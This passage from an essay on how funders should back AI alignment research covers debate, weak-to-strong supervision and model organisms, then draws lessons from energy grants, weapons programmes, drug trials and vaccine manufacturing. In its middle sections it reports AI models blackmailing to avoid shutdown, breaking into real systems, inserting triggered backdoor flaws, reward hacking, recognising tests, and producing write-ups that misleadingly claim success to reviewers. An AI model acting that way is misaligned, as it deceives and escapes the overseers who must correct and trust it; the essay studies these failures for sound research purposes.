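This assumes that both sides play perfectly, and it doesn't address the tangled arguments that stalled Barnes's experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits a newer set of rules, the prover-estimator protocol, with progress on this problem. But *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that theoretical work has overlooked what training would produce.

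Experiments with judges have had mixed results, as the titles *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions* (2022) and *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (2023) show. One difficulty is that a judge may already know the answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses this by accounting for what judges believed before the debate. Debate helped people, especially those who were less confident to begin with. When weaker language models were the judges, the effect ranged from a clear improvement to a loss of accuracy.

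Training a large model through debate can take a huge number of judgements, and paying people for all of them would be slow and expensive. A weaker AI judge would be cheaper, but it doesn't work reliably yet, which makes it hard to turn debate into a usable method. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging.

Researchers have also started to train models with debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where one model scores another's work and the model being scored may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. The researchers leave larger training runs to future work, along with "fuzzy" tasks that have no automatic check, where they think this kind of supervision would be most valuable. The published research suggests that debate is still in development, though a lab could already be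 using it without saying so.

Debate hasn't come into use in eight years, but that doesn't mean it has failed. It is meant to supervise answers that people can't check, and for most of that time they could check nearly everything a model produced. Preference learning also came into use only after models improved. The danger is that people may need debate before it is ready.

### Why five out of six is not a success rate

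These cases are famous largely because most of them succeeded. An idea that was dropped after one workshop paper has little chance of appearing in a history like this. Five successes would be a rate of 25% if researchers published 20 serious demonstrations in the same period, but only 1% if they published 500, and nobody has counted how many there were. The example of a funder with 40 units assumed that one approach in ten would work, and we can't tell from these histories whether that is too high or too low.

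Unpublished results make the sample less representative. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* describes a test of inoculation prompts on a more realistic set of cheating examples. None of the prompts clearly reduced the misalignment, and the results, which were intended for one of the papers on the method, didn't go in. A funder who had read only that paper would have been too optimistic. Secrecy in labs has the opposite effect, since it hides methods that did reach use.

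Most of the successes also don't address the hardest part of alignment, which is preventing a model's own bad behaviour. The probes in Gemini, Constitutional Classifiers and Moonshot's filter all guard against people who misuse a model. Preference learning became popular because it made models more helpful. Only inoculation prompting clearly targets a model's own bad behaviour, and it is the newest of the five. These methods are good evidence that safety ideas can become products, but weaker evidence that ideas for controlling a deceptive model will.

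A fair count would start with a complete list of the demonstrations from one year, say 2022, compiled before anyone checked what became of them. Funders' records would be a good source because they include projects that never led to a paper. The people counting would have to define use in advance, for example as a month of running on a released model, and labs would have to tell them, in confidence if necessary, which methods they use and where the ideas came from. It would also help to count the methods that labs developed without an earlier demonstration. If there are many, demonstrations may matter less than these histories suggest.

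Every demonstration should be given the same number of years to come into use before it is counted as a success or failure. Suppose 30 out of 100 demonstrations from 2020 were in use after five years, and 10 out of 100 from 2024 were in use after one. Combining the two groups gives 20%, which would understate how many eventually succeed, because most of the newer ones haven't had time to come into use.

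The count should also record how much each method cost to develop. None of the labs has published a total for any of them, so the best evidence is how many people worked on each one and for how long. Finally, the count should record why work on the other ideas stopped. Some will have failed in realistic tests, and some, perhaps like debate, will have come before anyone needed them. Others will have worked, but nobody funded the next step. A funder could revive those by moving money from new demonstrations to development.

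## Whether results on today's models hold for stronger ones

Some of the methods that came into use had to change a great deal when researchers moved them to larger models or longer prompts, but the researchers could see what went wrong. Today's demonstrations may also have to give funders evidence about models that don't exist yet, including models whose work people can't check. Researchers can't run experiments on those models, so they use stand-ins.

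### Supervising a model that knows more

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small model play the human supervisor and a large one play the superhuman model. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it answer new questions, and trained the large model on those answers, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that weak supervision recovers:

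PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, its student 75%, and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. Researchers hope the large model can already do the task and needs the supervisor only to show it which task to do.

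The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
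| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

The trends with student size are more worrying than the averages. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language benchmarks but less of it on chess, so a forecast based on only one of these tasks would have been wrong for the other. Results were worst on predicting preferences, the task closest to how labs train chatbots.

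Burns and colleagues call their methods "proofs-of-concept" and don't recommend using them. They also give two reasons the real problem may be harder. Future models will be trained on a great deal of text about people, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's mistakes. And GPT-4's training text contained human-level work on tasks like these, whereas no text contains superhuman work.

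Later research supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor has to generalise well. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger gains when the student and supervisor were closer in size. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models learned from weak supervision in maths and science, which their pretraining had covered well, but failed on graph problems. Llama models failed in all three areas. On maths, Llama's training scores rose quickly, but much of its written reasoning didn't support its correct answers.

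The most impressive score comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a test of chat preferences and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student model had four billion.

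The team then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could have been noise. The method only works if the large model clearly prefers one of two answers before any training, and its preferences on the production data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly, since they tried only one way of asking. Even so, a funder who had seen only the 0.78 would have expected a much larger improvement.

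Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents found fixes for ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, and the best fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That gap is smaller than the one between Wen's supervisor and student, so the result gives little evidence about a model many generations ahead.

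### Planted and unplanted misbehaviour

The same question applies to dangers demonstrated in model organisms. The best-known model organisms come from the 2024 sleeper agents study, led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against examples of bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the problem.

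This is good evidence that safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place, but much weaker evidence that models will develop such behaviour by themselves, because the researchers put it there. Critics also object to experiments that only tempt a model to misbehave. They argue that a model that reasons well within a contrived story may choose blackmail if the story includes it as a way out. In their view, this shows that the model's training is brittle, but not that it has goals of its own.

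Some later cases answer the first objection. Claude 4 blackmailed people in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down, though nobody had set out to train it to do so. Other cases answer the second objection because they happened outside invented scenarios. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after a contractor's misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In a separate UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The models were deliberately run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic blames poor operational security, as well as motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

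Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes more ordinary examples from everyday work, in which AI systems produce write-ups that convince reviewers the systems have accomplished something when they haven't. These write-ups occasionally fool even a reviewer told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

In most of these cases, the model overstepped in order to finish a task or appear to have finished it, whereas a sleeper agent waits for a signal. A fix for one problem may therefore not work on the other. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* raises a related concern about probes: researchers who have no real examples of a dangerous output must invent some, then check that the probe also detects real ones.

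Unplanted behaviour can also be harder to trace. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Removing the training examples that showed such a trait often worked surprisingly poorly. Much of the cause was the "teacher" model that wrote the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having another teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data carry the traits. People who build a model organism usually know what they put in, so model organisms are an easier test for fixes.

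Researchers disagree about how well the behaviour of today's models predicts that of stronger ones. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano argues that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that hacks a website for a reward and one that tries to take over a government. On this view, small failures in today's models are evidence about how stronger ones could fail. Good behaviour may be weaker evidence. Hubinger, writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones.

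### Training on actions and training on reasons

Anthropic used Claude 4's blackmail to study how far a fix carries over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of invented dilemma that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of examples.

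| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples look least like the test, because the model only talks to a user and it is the user who has the dilemma. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this revision, misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the explanations mattered far more than the topic.

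The last two rows look equally good on the test itself, but the model trained on advice did best overall in a broader automated audit. Training on cases like the test hadn't reduced misbehaviour on such audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on cases like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods. Sonnet 4.5's clean test results already depended partly on its recognising tests, and they may also reflect practice on similar cases.

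Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of another set of documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

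The two companies used different models and documents, so both results could be right. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A result can therefore depend on earlier training that the experiment didn't vary.

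Anthropic has used its techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized models. It has no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice experiment seems to be an exception worth copying. It also shows that researchers can learn a lot about a method with fairly little effort by testing it in situations very different from its training.

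### When every approach fails for the same reason

Backing many methods protects a funder if the methods fail on stronger models for unrelated reasons, but much less if they fail for the same reason. For example, twenty successful demonstrations on an older model could all have depended on the model writing down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

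Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He calls attempts to shape how models generalise "very correlated", meaning they could fail together, because very capable models might learn to do whatever gets rewarded in training, regardless of how developers set up the details. Monitoring methods could also fail together, once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out.

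In the example of the funder with 40 units, each approach had an independent 10% chance of working. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that every approach fails on strong models for one common reason that demonstrations can't reveal. To keep each approach's overall chance at 10%, give it a 20% chance if the common failure doesn't happen. The chance of success with 20 demonstrations is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20) = 49%.

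| Plan for 40 units | Independent failures | 50% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Develop two untested approaches | 19% | 18% |
| 20 perfect demonstrations, then one development | 88% | 49% |
| 20 imperfect demonstrations, then one development | 31% | 25% |

"Perfect" now means perfect apart from the shared failure. Demonstrations still do better than untested development, but their advantage is much smaller. With a 25% chance of shared failure, the middle of Christiano's range, the 49% figure would rise to 71%.

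If the funder gets another 20 units, spending them on 20 more demonstrations of the same kind raises the chance of success only from 49.4% to 50.0%. A better plan is to divide the original 20 demonstrations between two groups of ideas that rest on different assumptions, and use the new units to develop one idea from each. If each group has an independent 50% chance that all its ideas fail together, the chance that at least one method works is 69%.

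So once a funder has a reasonable number of projects, the variety of their assumptions matters more than their number. But the funder also has to develop ideas that rest on different assumptions. If it can develop only one idea, it is back at 49%, unless it can wait to see which assumption holds on stronger models. Then it also gets 69%, if it still has time to finish.

Researchers may not provide this variety on their own. In an experiment by Wen's team, nine AI agents that were each given a different starting direction progressed faster and reached a higher score than nine agents without assigned directions, which soon settled on a few kinds of method. But different methods can still share an assumption. A funder could ask each applicant what would have to be true of a much stronger model for the method to work, and group the proposals by the answers.

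### What each side would accept as evidence

The case for cheap demonstrations depends on whether results on one generation of models predict results on the next. To test this, researchers could take 20 methods that passed on an older model and 20 that failed, and run them all unchanged on a newer one. If 12 of the methods that had passed worked on the newer model, and only 3 of those that had failed did, demonstrations would be a useful guide to what works on later models. If 6 of the first group and 5 of the second worked, the case for funding more demonstrations would be weak.

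People who want usable methods from the start would look at how released models behave in situations that neither training nor testing covered. Anthropic's broad audit and the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 are both steps towards this. If such transfers start to succeed regularly, these people should give small experiments more credit.

More successes of this kind wouldn't satisfy most supporters of foundational work, because people could still check what those models did. A more relevant experiment would use a task that the human supervisors can't judge but that something else can. Mathematics is one candidate, since a computer can check a formal proof that the supervisors don't understand. A theory that predicted where a method would stop working would also be relevant.

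Theorists should also say what evidence would count against their approach. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC is betting that researchers can automatically find explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, and use them to predict its behaviour in new situations. Christiano thinks that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

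The sides would also have to agree on what failure means. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that existing methods can't be expected to scale when they don't align even current models. Christiano replied that he counts a method as broken only when nobody can use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. The incidents of 2026 already count as failures by the commenter's standard, but the methods haven't broken yet by Christiano's.

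## What small early bets have bought in other fields

Nobody has yet counted how many alignment demonstrations led to useful results. Governments have funded energy technology, weapons, medicines and vaccines for much longer, and economists and auditors have checked the results of some of that spending. None of these fields closely resembles alignment, mainly because people working in them can usually tell when a project has succeeded.

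### Small grants to energy companies

The best evidence on small early grants comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which 11 US federal agencies fund research by small companies. Companies first compete for a Phase 1 award of about $150,000. Nine months later, the winners can apply for a Phase 2 award of $1 million.

Companies that win grants usually do better than those that don't, but they may have been better companies to begin with. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) dealt with this problem by comparing companies ranked just above and just below the cutoff for US Department of Energy grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and a separate decision set the number of awards. If a competition had three awards, the companies ranked third and fourth were probably about equally good, so a large difference in how they did later is probably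 due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The sample had over 5,000 applicants, according to Research Money's *Using research findings to design a better SBIR for Canada*.

A Phase 1 award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that the chance rose from 10% to 19%. At $150,000 per award, that is about $1.7 million in grants for each extra company that raised venture capital.

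ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, quotes Howell's explanation that the money pays for "proof-of-concept work that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology." This is what supporters of cheap demonstrations hope for. Howell thinks the effect probably isn't explained by investors treating an award as a sign of quality. The effect was stronger for companies short of cash.

The larger Phase 2 awards did much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that they had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by citations. But almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of those had raised venture capital. The rules excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Phase 2 therefore lost many of the companies that Phase 1 had helped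 most, so its poor results are weak evidence against large grants in general.

Alignment funders could copy the small first grant and avoid the restrictive rules for the second. A researcher whose demonstration reveals a better idea should be able to ask for money to develop that idea. But the energy companies had venture capitalists looking for profitable technology. A safety method that only adds cost has no such investors, so after a successful demonstration it may depend on a few labs and one large foundation. The evidence also comes from applied work. Howell's later report for the Department of Energy (2019) covers two programmes, one in energy efficiency and renewables and one in fossil energy.

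Early money doesn't always help. Many US states give tax credits to angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. According to Howell's summary for NBER, the credits increased the number of such investments by about 18% but don't seem to have created high-tech companies or jobs. Much of the money went to slow-growing companies or into deals that would have happened anyway. A funder could likewise achieve little by paying for toy experiments that students would have run anyway.

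Alignment funders could repeat Howell's comparison using their own records of applicants who narrowly won or lost. Even a simple randomised trial would need about 240 winners and 240 losers to have a good chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 19%. Manifund's example funding round had 33 winners, so funders would have to pool their records and agree on what to count as success.

### Weapons and immature technology

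The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has studied for decades what happens when the military starts developing a weapon before its technology is ready. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) assessed 62 weapons systems. Costs rose by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technology and by 2.6% in those that began with mature technology.

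The comparison doesn't prove that waiting for mature technology saves this much. Programmes with mature technology may also have been less ambitious, and easier projects would probably have stayed closer to budget anyway.

GAO later tested which practices are associated with smaller overruns. One relevant practice is to show, before development starts, that each critical technology works in something close to its final form. Another is to test a prototype of the whole system before the critical design review, when the military decides whether the design is ready to build. The table combines data from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019 and 2022) and *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020).

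| Year | Programmes | Critical technologies close to final form | Whole-system prototype tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17 | Lower cost and schedule growth | No significant link reported |
| 2020 | 21 | No significant link reported | 30 percentage points less schedule growth |
| 2022 | 27 | No significant link reported | 26 points less cost growth per unit, 31 points less schedule growth |

In 2020, schedules grew by 13% in programmes that had tested a prototype of the whole system and by 43% in those that hadn't. This fits the rule of grading a system by its least mature part. A team can test every component of a missile, or of a monitoring system, and still find that the components don't work together.

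The samples are small, and they overlap from year to year, so the three results aren't independent. GAO had too few programmes to draw conclusions about several practices. In 2020 it used a 90% confidence level, at which about one in ten comparisons will look significant by chance even if there is no real link. The 2022 analysis also found that programmes that tried out their manufacturing on a pilot production line had longer delays, which GAO couldn't explain.

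McKeon (2012), in *Review and Analysis of GAO Reports on Major Weapon Systems*, is more sceptical about readiness levels, the scale on which the imaginary probe went from 3 to 9. He followed eight programmes through GAO's reports from 2003 to 2011. Six had significant delays and cost overruns after declaring their technology mature, and he concludes that readiness levels are a poor guide to how a programme will perform. This is a fair reason not to trust a label, but the study has no comparison group of immature programmes, which might have done even worse. McKeon also found that the GAO reports often neglected software, where much of the risk in a large weapons programme lies.

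The military also has a fast track, which is supposed to deliver a working prototype or a finished system within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, some of which had only been tested in a laboratory. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology and reached full production within five years, but a programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines will take 14 years to provide its first usable capability. A lab that adopts an immature safety method because a deadline is near could face a similar delay.

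This evidence supports testing before large commitments, but it doesn't support tests as simple as the card game. GAO generally counts a technology as mature only at level 7 or above, where a prototype works in realistic conditions. The card game was at level 3, and even the probe's $2 million prototype reached only level 6. Missile designers also work to more stable requirements than safety researchers, whose methods have to work on models that keep changing.

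### How often drugs fail after passing a test

Medicine has the most complete record of what happens to ideas after they pass an early test. A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks safety, Phase 2 checks whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 tests it on more people and compares it with other treatments.

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) uses data on about 186,000 trials of more than 21,000 compounds between January 2000 and October 2015. It follows each combination of drug and disease from phase to phase and fills some gaps with assumptions, for example that a drug seen in Phases 1 and 3 also passed Phase 2. The table shows the results for programmes run by companies.

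| | All drugs | Cancer drugs | Vaccines for infectious diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 66.4% | 57.6% | 76.8% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 48.6% | 32.7% | 58.2% |
| Phase 3 to approval | 59.0% | 35.5% | 85.4% |
| Phase 1 to approval | 13.8% | 3.4% | 33.4% |

The paper gives 58.3% as the overall figure for Phase 2, but its figures for the separate disease groups average 48.6%, so the table uses 48.6%.

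Multiplying the first three percentages for all drugs gives 19%, not the overall rate of 13.8%, because nearly 9,000 programmes were still in Phase 2 or 3 when the data ended. Wong and colleagues count these programmes as successes in the phases they had passed but leave them out of the overall rate. This tends to make the overall rate too low, because programmes that fail early finish sooner. Including very recent alignment demonstrations in a count would have the same effect.

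The rate depends heavily on the counting method. An older method, which doesn't fill the gaps, gives 6.9% on the same data. Two earlier studies found about 10%. The data are also more than ten years old, and the rate for cancer drugs was rising when they ended.

Even so, a funder can infer little from one success. Drugs that enter Phase 3 have already been through two rounds of trials in people, under rules set by regulators, yet about four in ten don't go on to approval. For cancer drugs, it is nearly two in three. Some of these failures are commercial, because companies can also drop a drug that works. But alignment demonstrations are usually less realistic than drug trials, so a funder should expect successful ones to be followed by failure at least as often.

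Toy models are more like the laboratory and animal studies that come before Phase 1. Wong and colleagues note that people often quote success rates of 1% to 3% for drug development. They say their own rates are much higher because they count only drugs that reached human trials.

Success rates also determine how many programmes a funder needs to back. For a 90% chance of at least one approval, a funder would need 6 independent vaccine programmes, 16 average drug programmes or 67 cancer drug programmes. Nobody knows whether methods for controlling a deceptive model will succeed about as often as vaccines or as cancer drugs, so the right number of projects to fund could differ by a factor of about ten.

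Knowing in advance which patients a treatment should help is one way to improve the odds. Programmes that used a biomarker, such as a genetic marker, to choose suitable patients succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the others. The comparison is rough because these figures use the older counting method and most of the biomarker trials were for cancer. The equivalent in alignment would be a theory that predicts which models a method will work on.

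Alignment funders can copy the way drug companies put each drug through progressively harder and more expensive tests. They can't yet copy the final approval step, because no regulator has defined what an alignment method must achieve to be approved. Drug companies also test their drugs on humans, who will be the ones taking them, while alignment researchers have to test methods meant for future models on today's models.

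### Building vaccine factories before the results

Drug companies normally wait for trial results before building factories, so they don't waste money on drugs that fail. During the COVID-19 pandemic, waiting did much more harm. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey et al., 2021) puts the monthly toll in January 2021 at 300,000 deaths and about $500 billion in lost output. Governments therefore paid companies to build factories while the trials were still running. The largest American effort, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 and backed several vaccines based on different technologies.

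A simple rule shows when this makes sense. Suppose a vaccine has a probability p of working, a factory costs C, and having the factory ready early is worth B. If the vaccine works, the government would have needed the factory anyway, so building it early wastes money only if the vaccine fails. Building early is therefore worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

The time saved has to be worth more than twice the cost of the factory if the chance of success is one in three, and more than nine times the cost if it is one in ten.

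Ahuja and colleagues estimate that raising the COVID-19 vaccine capacity available in January 2021 from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year was worth $1.75 trillion to the world, but would have brought manufacturers only about $30 billion in extra revenue. With so small a share of the benefit, companies would have built far too little capacity on their own.

The economists also compared their model's August 2020 recommendations with what governments did. All the benefits in the table are relative to building nothing before approval.

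| | Capacity built early for vaccines that won approval (courses) | Estimated benefit | Vaccination complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, actual | 0.45 billion | $390 billion | July 2021 |
| US, recommended | 1.05 billion | $557 billion | March 2021 |
| World, actual | 3.75 billion | $1,606 billion | June 2022 |
| World, recommended | 7.12 billion | $2,749 billion | October 2021 |

These are model results and forecasts from February 2021, and the economists were assessing a policy they had recommended. They acknowledge that the vaccines did better than their model predicted, either because the world was lucky or because they had underestimated the chances of success. They also say that because so many vaccines succeeded, spreading the money over several candidates had not been critical so far. It was still a sensible precaution, since nobody could have known this in advance, and the successes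 included mRNA vaccines, a technology no approved vaccine had used before.

In the model, rich countries gained most from backing many candidates, including some at an early stage, while poorer countries did best by backing only those most likely to succeed. Alignment funders differ in a similar way. A foundation with $1 billion a year can also afford to back approaches that are unlikely to work, while a small funder that intends to pay for development itself may have to choose the one or two most promising.

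Ahuja and colleagues also compare ways of paying. The government can pay for the factory whether or not the vaccine works (a push contract) or promise to buy the vaccine if it works (a pull contract). Suppose two companies each need a $100 million factory, and their chances of success are 80% and 20%. Paying for both factories costs $200 million. The weaker company would accept a pull contract only if it paid at least $500 million for success. If the government can't tell which company is which, it has to offer both the same amount and will pay $500 million on average. The economists therefore recommend paying most of the cost in advance, leaving companies with some of the risk so that those with hopeless candidates don't apply, and adding a reward for speed.

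This advice works only if the government can see what a factory costs and whether it exists. The economists say that for research, it is harder to estimate costs and to decide which activities deserve the money. A prize for results can then work better, because only companies that expect to succeed will invest. Alignment research has the same difficulty, but it lacks the agreed test of success that a prize requires. Funders could still offer prizes for narrow results that people can check, as Anthropic did for jailbreaks.

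As with vaccines in the pandemic, having an alignment method a few months earlier would benefit many people. This is a reason to pay early for things that any successful method would need, such as computing power, realistic test environments and trained reviewers. It is a much weaker reason to build full-scale versions of individual methods before testing them. A new idea for controlling deceptive models lacks the advantages that vaccine developers had: years of earlier research, an unusually high success rate, and agreement on what the trials should measure.

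### Directed and undirected research

All of this money went to people trying to make something. Supporters of foundational work argue that the most important advances often come from researchers with no product in mind. In the 1960s, two American government studies tried to measure how often this happens and reached opposite conclusions.

The Defense Department's Project Hindsight traced 20 weapons systems back to about 700 key advances. Nearly all came from research directed at a practical need, and 0.3% came from undirected science. The National Science Foundation then funded a study, TRACES, which traced five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video tape recorder, back to about 340 key events. About 70% of those events came from research with no practical mission.

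Much of the gap comes from how far back each study went. Hindsight mostly covered about 20 years, starting in 1945, while TRACES went back about 50. In TRACES, research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so a study that stops at 20 years would miss much of it.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an innovation depends on 70 undirected advances and 30 directed ones, and that 80% of the undirected advances but only 20% of the directed ones are more than 20 years old. A study limited to the past 20 years would include 14 undirected advances and 24 directed ones. The cutoff alone would lower the undirected share from 70% to 37%.

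That is still far above 0.3%, so other differences must matter too. The two studies covered different kinds of invention, and both depended on judgments about which research counted as directed. Each study's conclusion also suited the agency that paid for it. Both started from successes and worked backwards, so neither measured how much research of either kind produced nothing useful. Histories of successful alignment methods have the same weakness.

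For alignment, the relevant period depends on how much time is left before superintelligence. Someone who expects it in three years can't wait 20 years for undirected research to produce results, but can use the results of earlier research, as Google did with probes. Someone who expects to have 30 years should give more weight to TRACES.

In a more recent and narrower study, Howell and three colleagues examined how precisely a funder should specify what it wants. The US Air Force traditionally asked small companies to solve very specific problems, such as replacing silver paint on advanced aircraft with another coating. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. The researchers compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost in each type of competition.

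According to NBER, winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology. It also led to more patents and more original ones. Winning a traditional competition had no measurable effect on any of these, either in the same period or between 2003 and 2017. This is partly because the open competitions attracted different companies, many of them start-ups that had not worked for the military before. But open awards also helped more among companies that applied to both kinds, and traditional competitions worked better when their topics were less specific.

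This supports leaving part of an alignment budget open to problems that the funder hasn't thought of. It is little evidence for funding pure theory, because even the companies in the open competitions were trying to build something the Air Force would use. The Air Force could also show that a technology was useful by adopting it, but an alignment funder may receive better ideas through an open competition and still have trouble recognising them. It would therefore need reviewers who can judge proposals outside their own specialities.

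## Whether funders stop projects that are failing

The options argument for cheap demonstrations assumes that the funder will drop the ideas that do badly and pay to finish the ones that do well. A small change to an earlier example shows how much depends on this. A wild idea costs 20 units to develop and turns out to be worth either 0 or 40, with equal odds, so learning its value first is worth 10 units. Now suppose the funder drops only a share q of bad ideas and has the money to finish only a share m of good ones. Finishing a good idea gains 20 units and finishing a bad one loses 20, so the option is worth

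0.5 × 20m − 0.5 × 20(1 − q) = 10(m + q − 1).

A funder who finishes every good idea but drops only half of the bad ones gets 5 units instead of 10. If the funder also drops half of the good ones, it gets nothing and has still paid for the demonstration.

### Projects that change their goals

Someone who holds a stock option can easily tell when to let it go, because the market sets a price they can't influence and the option expires on a fixed date. Adner and Levinthal (2004) point out in *What Is Not a Real Option* that research projects usually lack these features. A project has no market price, its value changes with the team's own work, and it has no natural end.

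They also describe an "impossibility of proving failure". A team that misses a target has shown only that it couldn't reach it with the time and money it had. It might succeed with another year, or the technology might suit a different purpose. If the imaginary lie-detecting probe failed on real conversations, its developers could ask for money to try a new design, or suggest using the probe to detect when a model is unsure of its facts. Either could be a good idea, but a funder who always agrees will never end the project, and the option's calculated value will have been wrong from the start.

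Teams sometimes stop their own projects, as Google DeepMind's did with much of its sparse autoencoder research. Adner and Levinthal explain that stopping is harder for the manager of a single project, who is "being the option" and may lose a career if it ends, than for an executive with many projects, who is "holding the option" and can drop one without much pain. One technology company they spoke to kept a "death row" of projects that it had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving. Having no end date also makes a project look more valuable on paper, because longer options are calculated to be worth more.

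They propose fixing the targets, the deadline and the intended use at the start, but the funder may then discard unexpected discoveries. They therefore think options reasoning suits a foreign factory better than a new technology with many possible uses. Most alignment demonstrations are more like the new technology.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow reply in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that rules set at the start ignore what the team learns later. In their view, the chance to change direction is part of what makes an option valuable. In their example, a company team planned a large, irreversible investment in services using Bluetooth, then a new wireless technology. McGrath persuaded the team to start with small markets and test as many assumptions as it could at low cost. The company later moved the project into an existing business and closed the separate venture,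 which was easier because it had spent so little.

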